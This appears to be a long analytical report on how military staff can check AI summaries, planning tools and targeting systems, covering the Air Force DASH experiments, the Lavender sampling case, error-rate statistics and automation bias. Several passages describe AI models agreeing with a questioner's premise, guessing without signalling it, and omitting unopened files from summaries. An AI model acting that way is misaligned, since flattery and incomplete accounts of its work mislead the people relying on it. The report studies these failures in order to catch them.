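A language model writes a summary piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The software around it often searches a database first and gives the model the documents it finds. This makes made-up content less common, but the summary can still depart from the documents.

Stadelmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It replied that the surgeon was his mother. The question resembled a well-known riddle about sexism whose answer is "mother". A similar error in intelligence work might involve a convoy that has driven north in every report for a month but drove south today. If the summary has it going north again, a reader who has followed the convoy will see nothing unusual and can find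 the mistake only by checking the original report.

A model may also guess when it lacks a fact, and its wording may not show that it guessed. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 300, it guesses wrongly on 180 (60 percent) and declines to answer 120. It has then given 880 answers, of which about one in five is wrong.

A second model that knows as much but guesses on only 4 percent of the other 300 questions would give 12 wrong answers and decline 288 times. An intelligence staff might well prefer the second model, since analysts know to look for the answer when a model declines, but not when it gives a wrong one. However, a model may guess at a different rate when summarising a set of documents than it does on a test of general knowledge.

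A summary can be false without outright invention if it leaves out the uncertainty in its source. Suppose report 14 on the warehouse reads: "A source of unknown reliability saw heavy lorries, possibly missile transporters." The summary reads: "Missile transporters arrived at the warehouse (report 14)." The citation is real, and the report does mention transporters, but the summary has dropped the source's unknown reliability and the word "possibly". The citation also makes the sentence look already checked. To find the error, a reviewer has to open the report, find the passage and check whether the summary is more certain than the report.

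Specialised language increases the risk of error. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force team behind several recent planning experiments, warns that language models may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms. Probasco and colleagues caution against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge the mood of social movements across the Middle East. A reviewer who does not know the dialect or acronym will not notice the error, so someone who knows it has to compare the summary with the original.

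The wording of a question can also shape the answer. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that algorithms tend to agree with the questioner and that several studies have found a tendency towards escalation. An officer who asks "What shows that the warehouse holds missiles?" is likely to get a list of reasons to think it does. The officer can start a new session and ask what the warehouse holds and which reports disagree. If the conclusion changes with the question, it rested partly on the officer's assumption.

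The same question can also produce different answers, because most systems choose among likely words partly at random. If two runs disagree on whether the missiles have left, the reviewer should go back to the documents. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Manson mentions a safeguard in which the AI checks its own answer before releasing it. This may catch a mistake, but the check isn't independent, because the same model is rereading the same documents.

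Changing the model can alter the answers without the staff noticing. Levinson (2025), a software entrepreneur and Space Force officer, suggests in *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* that small units keep a fixed set of 20 to 50 test cases for each task and rerun it whenever the model or the instructions change. An expert in the subject would score the results in an ordinary spreadsheet. Such a test can reveal that a new model drops more caveats than the old one, but not whether a particular summary is right.

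### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, partly because looking for them takes so long. Suppose a summary of 200 reports makes 12 statements about a warehouse. At two minutes per statement, a reviewer can trace all 12 to their sources in 24 minutes. But the reviewer would have to read all 200 reports to be sure that none contradicts the summary. At three minutes per report, that would take ten hours and repeat the reading the summary was supposed to save.

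The most damaging omission is often a single contrary report. If 30 reports describe deliveries to the warehouse and one describes a convoy taking the missiles away last night, a summary of the main themes may leave out the convoy, even though every sentence in the summary is true and correctly cited.

A summary may also leave out problems that occurred while the model was producing it. If 40 of 200 reports fail to open and the summary omits this, the reader will assume that it covers all 200.

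Ordinary software can catch that failure without relying on what the model reports. It can record which files the search found, which ones opened and which ones the summary cites, and show the counts beside the summary. If 200 files were found, 160 opened and 9 cited, a reviewer can start by checking why 40 did not open and why so few were cited.

Contrary evidence needs a different check. A second analyst can spend 15 minutes searching the reports for signs that the main conclusion is wrong, such as departures from the warehouse or civilian deliveries. They do this before reading the summary so that it doesn't influence what they look for. Staff can also test the system in advance by adding a contrary report to a practice set and checking whether the summary includes it.

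Automatic scores are less help. Levinson recalls using one called ROUGE, which measures how much wording a machine's summary shares with one written by a person. It can reveal that a whole topic is missing. But "the missiles have left" and "the missiles have not left" share nearly all their words, so a summary that confused them could still score highly.

### Plans that look complete

Planning software needs a description of the situation, a list of possible actions and a measure of success. It combines the actions, removes the combinations that break its rules and ranks the rest. A language model can also write a plan directly, but it may not have applied any rules. In both cases the reviewer receives a tidy sequence of steps, with little information about the inputs or rules behind it.

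Some plans fail because of an assumption that nobody wrote down. A plan to strike a warehouse might depend on a tanker aircraft that another headquarters has already reserved. The conflict will not appear in the plan if the software had no data on the reservation. Reviewers can ask for a list of everything that has to be true for the plan to work, with the source and date of each item. They can then change one item at a time and rerun the software. If losing one tanker moves the top plan to last place, somebody should telephone the tanker unit before the commander approves the plan.

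Other plans contain a step that cannot work. An aircraft may lack the range for the route, or the forecast cloud may block its camera. A separate calculator can check distances, fuel and timing. Specialists have to check the parts of the plan that the calculator's rules do not cover, because a general planner may not know enough about sensors to notice a problem.

Predictions about the enemy are harder to check. Probasco and colleagues distinguish between forecasts based on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and forecasts of what people will do. They cite research showing that few combat models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on such laws. If a plan has an "80 percent chance of success", the reviewer should find out how much of that number comes from flight times and how much from a guess about the enemy's reaction.

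A plan can also be feasible but serve the wrong goal. Suppose the commander wants to stop missile attacks. Plan A destroys 40 targets, including two of the enemy's ten launchers, while Plan B destroys 25 targets, including nine of the launchers. Software that ranks plans by the number of targets destroyed will recommend Plan A. The arithmetic is correct and every step is feasible, so checking the details will not expose the problem. The reviewer has to compare the ranking measure with the commander's stated purpose.

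Militaries made this mistake before AI. In the podcast, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, recalls wars in which the Pentagon treated body counts as a sign of victory. Manson adds that Russia failed to assess Ukraine's will to fight, which mattered a great deal and is much harder to count than destroyed vehicles. Software strengthens the temptation to focus on countable results because it can improve them so quickly.

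### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning tools against human staffs in three Las Vegas experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build or adapt tools for each experiment, and the scenarios were unclassified so that private companies could take part.

| Experiment | Task | Speed with AI | Speed without AI | Quality |
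|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Mixed problems, from strikes to refuelling | Seven times as fast | Baseline | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Officially on par; validity of 70 percent in one case |
| DASH-3 | Plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent viable and valid; humans 48 percent |

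In DASH-1, US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they produced three times as many valid solutions the second time. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first scenario. A fairer design would have had half the staff use the AI first.

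Accounts of DASH-2 differ in tone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes accuracy on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the contrast between his caution and the press release's enthusiasm. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer would need to know both the sensor and the forecast to catch such an error.

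The number of plans makes this worse. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid. But the Department of War notes that a single change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70 to more than 90 percent, so most of the invalid plans in that case apparently had the same fault. Reviewers who find one invalid plan should therefore check the others for the same fault before moving on.

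DASH-3 produced the most striking result. Seven teams, six of them from companies, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The figures of 97 and 48 percent come from Ohlund's team and appear in Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Ohlund added that the team observed no hallucinations (outputs the AI had made up).

The human figure probably understates what planners can do in their normal jobs. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the scenario deliberately took people outside their usual training and put them under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. One participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The comparison still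 has some relevance because war also brings stress and unfamiliar problems, but it does not show that experienced planners get half their plans wrong.

The machine figure comes from the best tool, so it overstates how well AI tools perform in general. That tool's developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and a mistake in it could affect every plan. Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

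The example of a subtle error from DASH-2 involved the weather, but the simulation in DASH-3 could not fully include weather, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the tools had stopped choosing the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. The public accounts also do not explain how the graders defined "viable" and "tactically valid", and a plan could presumably meet both standards and still serve the wrong goal.

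Even if 97 percent of plans are valid, a reviewer still has work to do. If each of ten plans has an independent 3 percent chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is 26 percent. Plans from one tool are unlikely to be independent, though, because they draw on the same data. Most batches may be entirely sound and a few may be bad throughout. Comparing the ten plans with one another would not reveal a bad batch. A planner who uses the original documents to work out one plan independently has a better chance of detecting it.

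The series continued in July 2026 with a crew under a Space Force leader. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes faster work but gives no viability rates. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command decisions, but they will also make it harder to measure a plan's quality with a single percentage.

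### Signs and checks

In the table, "none" means that the output itself gives the reviewer no warning, so staff have to make the check routinely.

| Failure mode | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector used in new terrain or weather | Sudden change in the number of detections | Compare conditions with the operating limits; search some raw imagery without the boxes |
| Camouflage | None | Use another sensor; search unmarked areas |
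| Decoy | Object never moves or leaves tracks | Look for heat, signals and movement over time |
| Misleading confidence score | High scores on odd objects | Compare past scores with confirmed results |
| False alarms from a low base rate | More detections than the enemy has vehicles | Calculate precision; confirm with a second sensor |
| Invented fact | Precise claim without a source | Trace it to a document |
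| Lost caveat or unsupported citation | Summary sounds more certain than its source | Open the source and compare the wording |
| Omitted contrary report | None | Search for contrary evidence before reading the summary |
| Unreported obstacle | Fewer files opened than found | Read the software's file log |
| Agreement with the user's premise | Answer repeats the assumption in the question | Ask a neutral question in a new session |
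| Different answers to the same question | Repeated runs disagree | Return to the source documents |
| Unstated assumption in a plan | No list of conditions or dates | List the assumptions, change each one and run the software again |
| Infeasible step | Often none to a non-specialist | Recalculate range, fuel and timing; ask a specialist |
| Measurable but wrong goal | High score with little effect on the commander's aim | Compare the ranking measure with the commander's purpose |

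## Measuring error rates before and during use

Checking one output can show whether it is right, but a commander deciding how far to rely on a system also needs to know how often it is wrong. Tests before use give a first estimate. No test fully matches a real operation, so the unit also has to inspect a sample of the outputs it receives.

### Testing the software

A *test set* is a collection of examples with known answers that the developers keep out of the training data. For a launcher detector, it might be 5,000 images in which analysts have marked every launcher. The developers run the model on the images and count its false positives and false negatives.

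A test will understate a model's error rate if the test images closely resemble the training images. Suppose a satellite takes 20 pictures of one convoy in a single pass, and the developers train the model on 15 of them and test it on the other five. The model may do well on those five and much worse on the next convoy. Developers can avoid this by testing on images from places and dates that do not occur in the training data.

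A good test also produces a written record of the system's operating limits. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, limit assurance to a system "operating within its defined scope". A useful record names the model version, sensor, terrain, season and types of object, and gives the error rate and number of test items for each, because a scope such as "tested in desert" is too vague to help a reviewer. If the record lists 600 desert images taken by day and 12 taken at night, the reviewer knows to treat a night-time detection as an unconfirmed lead.

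Testing across four kinds of terrain, three sensors, day and night, and five types of object means covering 120 combinations, which would take 36,000 test items at 300 for each. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect. Developers therefore have to decide which combinations matter most, and the record should show which ones they left out.

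The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has tried to standardise such evidence for models that analyse imagery. In September 2024 it launched a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a model's development and test procedures. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, linked the pilot to the positive identification of targets, which he said determines whether the US is correct or may owe somebody an apology (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*).

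By May 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accredited firms could gain an advantage in competing for contracts.

Accreditation is evidence that a developer tested a model properly, but it does not establish the error rate for a unit's own sensor and terrain. NGA's announcement also specifies no minimum accuracy. A supplier that updates its model every month could release two or three new versions before the agency finishes reviewing the old one. NGA was also managing the development of Maven's models when it launched the pilot, so for those models it was setting a standard for its own work.

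### Testing the software with its users

The error rate of decisions made with the software can differ from the software's own error rate, because it also depends on how people review the output. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Careful reviewers reject 60 of the wrong targets and 45 good ones. They pass on 895 targets, of which 40 (4.5 percent) are wrong. Hurried reviewers reject only 10 wrong targets and 5 good ones. They pass on 985, of which 90 (9.1 percent) are wrong. With the same software, the hurried reviewers send the commander more than twice as many wrong targets.

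A test that leaves out the reviewers cannot show this difference. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, recommends evaluating the person and the machine as one system and testing them in conditions that match actual use, for example in field exercises and war games. US law similarly defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A trial in which the developers operate their own tool does not meet that definition.

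However, the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing has shrunk. Legis1 reports that the defense secretary told the office in May 2025 to cut its staff, and that the changes affected oversight of 173 weapon programmes.

The test has to include wrong outputs to measure how well reviewers catch them. If the software is wrong 3 percent of the time and each reviewer sees 50 outputs, most reviewers will see only one or two errors. Testers can add more errors without telling the reviewers how many.

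They also need a comparison group that does the same work without the software. Assigning people to the groups at random avoids the practice effect that may have inflated the AI's results in DASH-1, the Air Force's first planning experiment. The software may do worse than people. Two former Israeli military leaders told The Washington Post in 2024 that an audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

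### When a test result lapses

A test result applies to one version of a model in one set of conditions. An update can introduce new errors while correcting old ones. For example, a detector retrained to recognise burnt-out tanks might start labelling muddy but working tanks as wrecks. A new camera can also change the error rate, since it may have a lower resolution or view the ground from a different angle. A new region can matter even more. Maven's success rate reportedly fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines.

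The enemy's behaviour can change too. The Washington Post reports that Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that Israeli software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Even if developers had trained it to recognise the code, Hamas could have switched to another word the next day, and a test on old conversations would still have given a good result.

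Kapusta and colleagues call for "periodic or event-driven revalidation" and argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continued work to maintain it. In practice, an approval could have an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a software update or a move to another theatre. Developers can start by rerunning the old test set after an update, but a move requires new examples from the new theatre.

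A unit will know about an update or a move in advance, but it may get no warning that the enemy has changed its camouflage or code words. The unit has to keep checking the system's outputs during use to detect those changes.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a unit thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen outputs from a system and finds no errors. The system might still make some. If its true error rate were 1 percent, each output would have a 99 percent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely. The unit can therefore rule out an error rate above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, meaning that this method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20.

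For any number of checks *n*, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible after a clean result comes from this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Checks without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
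| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Errors raise the limit. With one error in 300 checks, it is about 1.6 percent, and with two it is about 2.1 percent.

A good overall result can hide a problem in a rare category. If only 15 of the 300 outputs concern buildings near schools or hospitals, and the check finds no errors, the error rate for those buildings could still be as high as 18 percent. Mistakes there may also do the most harm. To establish the same 1 percent limit for those buildings, the unit has to check about 300 outputs from that category alone.

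Calculating an overall error rate requires weighting each group's results by its share of all outputs. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs concern buildings such as schools, and 6 percent of them are wrong, compared with 1 percent of the other 9,500. That makes 30 errors plus 95, or 1.25 percent overall. A commander who saw only the overall rate would not know that the rate for these buildings was almost five times as high.

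This calculation works only if the sample is random. Staff can number the day's outputs and let a computer pick from the list. If they check the first 300 of the morning, or the 300 that are easiest to verify, the result applies only to outputs like those. The checks also have to be largely independent of one another. Suppose the 300 detections come from ten images, and a problem such as haze makes all the detections in an affected image wrong. The unit has then made only about ten separate checks, and even if it finds no errors, the error rate could be as high as 26 percent.

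Units may also be tempted to pick out the best result. If 20 units use a system with a true error rate of 1 percent and each makes 300 checks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will find no errors. Headquarters should pool all 6,000 checks instead of treating a unit that found no errors as a model for the rest.

Checking outputs cannot reveal what the software missed, so the unit has to sample the material that the software did not mark. A low base rate makes this difficult. In the earlier example, a detector examined 10,000 vehicles, found 90 of the 100 launchers and left 9,811 vehicles unmarked, including the ten launchers it missed. A random check of 300 unmarked vehicles would have a 73 percent chance of including none of the ten. Finding none would rule out an error rate above 1 percent among the unmarked vehicles, but 1 percent of 9,811 is 98 launchers, more than the detector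 found. A better method is to start from launchers that the unit knows about from other sources, such as intercepted signals, and count how many the detector marked.

### The Lavender sample

Lavender is the best-known reported case of an army using a random sample to approve a targeting system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At first the army used the scores only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of "several hundred" targets and found that Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use and no longer required officers to examine the raw intelligence behind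 each name.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024, updated in October 2026), it added that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

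The Washington Post's December 2024 account conflicts with the first part of the denial. Three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Two people said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said some poorly trained troops had attacked people without confirming the predictions. This suggests a rule existed, as the army maintains, but some soldiers did not follow it. Neither the newspaper nor the army's statements mention the random sample, so the 90 percent figure rests on +972 Magazine's sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the systems.

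If the account is right, the sample supports a rough estimate of the number of mistakes. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or 1.7 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors on each side of 10 percent has a 95 percent chance of including the true rate. With a small correction for error rates near zero, the range is roughly 7 to 14 percent. At its peak, Lavender listed 37,000 people. If the same rate applied to all of them, between about 2,600 and 5,100 were on the list by mistake.

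The measured error rate may not have applied to everyone on the list. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the list's size changed depending on the score needed to get on it. On days without enough targets, the army lowered that score. If the scores are informative, people with lower scores are more likely to be on the list by mistake. In an invented example, the list starts with 20,000 high-scoring people, of whom 2,000, or 10 percent, are errors. The army then lowers the required score and adds 17,000 people, of whom 5,100, or 30 percent, are errors. The error rate for the whole list almost doubles, to 19 percent. A sample from the original list could not have revealed this, so the army would have needed a new sample each time it lowered the required score.

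The average accuracy of a list also doesn't show how likely any one person on it is to be a Hamas member. One man might appear in several captured Hamas membership records, while another might have bought a second-hand phone from a Hamas member. Even on a list that is "90 percent accurate", the first is almost certainly a member and the second may well not be. An officer can tell them apart only by looking at the evidence on each. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, the protocol was to go ahead even when officers did not know whether the machine was right, because "statistically it's fine". An average can help a commander decide whether a tool is worth using or how many reviewers it needs, but it cannot replace the review of each name.

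B. defended the approach. Everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort judgement and nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in those weeks. But the army could have had analysts check the software's suggestions against other evidence, as its own rules required, and used a second sample to measure how many errors they caught. Instead, the sources said, officers often spent about 20 seconds checking only that the target was a man, a check that cannot catch a male civilian listed by mistake.

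### What counted as correct

The 90 percent figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One source asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without pay, or a former member. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers.

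If the people checking the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as correct. Suppose 30 of the 270 "correct" names in a sample of 300 belonged to people who worked for the Hamas government but did not fight. Under a definition limited to fighters, the error rate would rise from 10 to 20 percent without any change in the software. Anyone who reports an accuracy figure should write down the definition before the check begins and have two people apply it separately to some of the same cases. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague.

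The evidence used to check a name matters as much as the definition. If the staff confirmed a name by rereading the phone records that had produced Lavender's score, they would have repeated any error in those records. The evidence they used is not publicly known.

The army could name a Hamas member correctly and still attack the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Reviewers who checked only whether the named people in a sample belonged to Hamas might count such a case as correct, even though the army was tracking somebody else. If the name, the phone's owner and the person's presence at home are each right 90 percent of the time, and the three are independent, all of them are right only about 73 percent of the time. Only the figure for names resembles a reported one. A commander who wants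 to know how often attacks will hit the intended person has to measure errors at every stage.

### Monitoring for drift

The sources describe one sample, taken early in the war. One of them also said that Palestinians constantly changed phones, lost them or gave them to relatives as the fighting went on. Lavender relied partly on phone data, so this is an example of drift, and a check from the second week would not have reliably shown the error rate in the tenth.

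To detect drift, a unit can check a small random sample of outputs every day and decide in advance how many errors should trigger an investigation. Suppose 5 percent of a system's outputs are normally wrong and staff check 50 a day. They will find two or three errors on an average day. If they investigate whenever they find seven or more, they will have a false alarm about once every 85 days.

Keeping false alarms this rare makes staff slow to notice moderate changes. If the error rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, they have a 90 percent chance of noticing on the first day, but if it rises only to 10 percent, they have a 23 percent chance each day and will need more than four days on average. A force that struck 340 targets a day, as US forces did in Iran, would hit almost 1,500 in that time. Staff can shorten the delay by checking more outputs, or by adding up the errors over several days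 so that a run of slightly bad results also triggers an investigation.

Software can track some signs of drift without anyone checking the answers, such as changes in the number of detections, the average confidence score, the brightness of the images and the share of outputs that reviewers reject. These figures take almost no effort to collect, but each can change for several reasons. If reviewers rejected 8 percent of outputs in March and 2 percent in May, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

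### Planting items with known answers

A unit can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding outputs with known answers to their normal work. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a targeting cell, staff might take an old case in which the software mislabelled a fuel tanker as a launcher, change the date and place it in the queue without telling the reviewer that it is a test.

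Suppose staff plant 40 wrong outputs in a month and the reviewers reject 28 of them, or 70 percent. The reviewers also correctly reject 35 real outputs that month. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors (35 ÷ 0.7), and they missed about 15. Staff could not have made this estimate from ordinary records, which contain only the errors that somebody caught.

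The estimate is rough because only 40 errors were planted. The reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 82 percent, so between 8 and 29 errors might have got through. The numbers are also too small to rank individual reviewers fairly. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If staff plant only obvious mistakes, such as clouds labelled as buses, the reviewers will look better than they are.

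Staff should also plant correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If planted errors are too common, reviewers may become more suspicious than in normal work, and the unit will no longer be measuring their usual performance.

The most serious risk is that a planted target will be mistaken for a real one. The software has to remove each planted target as soon as the reviewer has decided, before it can reach a target list or another database. Staff should keep a separate record of every planted item and confirm that each one has been removed. If the software cannot guarantee prompt removal, the unit should run the test on a training copy of the system, even though reviewers may then realise that it is a test.

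### When nobody learns the right answer

All these methods need *ground truth*, the correct answer established by independent evidence. For a vehicle in the open, an analyst can often get it from another image. Finding out who was inside a building is much harder, and a strike may destroy the evidence.

The +972 Magazine article, reposted by Green Social Thought, reports that Israeli intelligence used to check after each assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The article's sources said that in the Gaza war the army dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI to save time. The air force reported only whether the building had been destroyed. The army may therefore have had no way to learn how accurate Lavender was in these cases.

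Inaccurate records can be worse than none because they can hide errors. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as "terrorists". An officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed. An intelligence source said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". An army that tested its targeting software against such records would count almost everyone killed as a correct result, making the software appear nearly perfect.

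A later Israeli intelligence database used a stricter method. It listed the dead by name and linked each death counted as certain to a specific piece of intelligence. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 militants as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, while an older estimate based largely on officers' reports had put the total at around 17,000. The army did not dispute these findings in its first response, but called the figures incorrect three weeks later. The database leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not name. Still, keeping certain and probable cases separate is good practice for any unit that records results.

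Investigations also give a skewed picture, because they usually follow a complaint or a news report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, a true error rate of 5 percent. Investigators look into the 40 strikes that attracted complaints and find that 20 were mistakes. Dividing those 20 mistakes by the 40 investigated strikes gives an error rate of 50 percent, which is far too high, while dividing them by all 1,000 strikes gives 2 percent, which is far too low.

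A fairer method is to choose some strikes at random for a full assessment before anyone knows how they turned out. The assessors should have the images and reports that the reviewers used, to see what went wrong, but they need new evidence to decide whether the target was right. The unit should also follow up a random sample of the outputs that reviewers rejected, or it will not find out how many real launchers they dismissed.

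Some cases will remain unresolved. Suppose assessors examine 300 strikes, establish the facts in 180 and find nine mistakes. The error rate among those 180 is 5 percent, but it holds for all 300 only if the other 120 are similar, and they may be the strikes in which the evidence burned or the witnesses died. The overall rate would be 3 percent if all 120 were correct and 43 percent if all were wrong. The unit should report the number of unresolved cases beside the error rate, so that the commander can see how much the rate depends on them.

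## How reviewers respond to AI recommendations

Reviewers may trust the software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and both affect how many errors they catch. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as accepting a wrong label, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an object that the software did not mark.

Reviewers need to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and becoming more suspicious of everything does not help them do that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who rejects every fifth output without looking will stop about 20 of the wrong ones and throw away about 180 of the 900 correct ones. Experiments on reviewers are therefore most useful when they compare reviewers' decisions with known right answers.

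More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 literature review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that mistakes keep reviewers alert. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day will see about five errors a day if one output in ten is wrong, but can go a month without seeing any if the rate is one in a thousand, and careful checking starts to feel pointless.

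When software becomes more accurate, reviewers can become so much less attentive that more errors get through than before. In a hypothetical example, software makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An update halves the errors to 50, but the reviewers relax and catch only half of those, so 25 get through.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

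*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in training, and was randomly right or wrong.

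Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people near the sample average and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest scores. The average was low, at about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the people who relied most on AI knew only a little about it. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject.

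These rates count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so they measure overall reliance on AI, only some of which was misplaced. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Greater knowledge may therefore have helped them choose which advice to follow, as well as how often to follow it.

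People's confidence in their own ability mattered too. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. This is reasonable, since somebody who cannot do the task has little to lose by taking advice. In a targeting cell, however, the least skilled reviewers, who most need to catch errors, may defer to the AI most readily.

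### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they counted how often people changed their answer to match wrong AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

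The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but the rate for each group depends on which trials are in the denominator.

| Trials counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Only trials with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials with wrong advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

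The figures in the top row include trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The modelled figures in the middle row do this and also adjust for differences between the groups, such as age and sex. They are the better guide to how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

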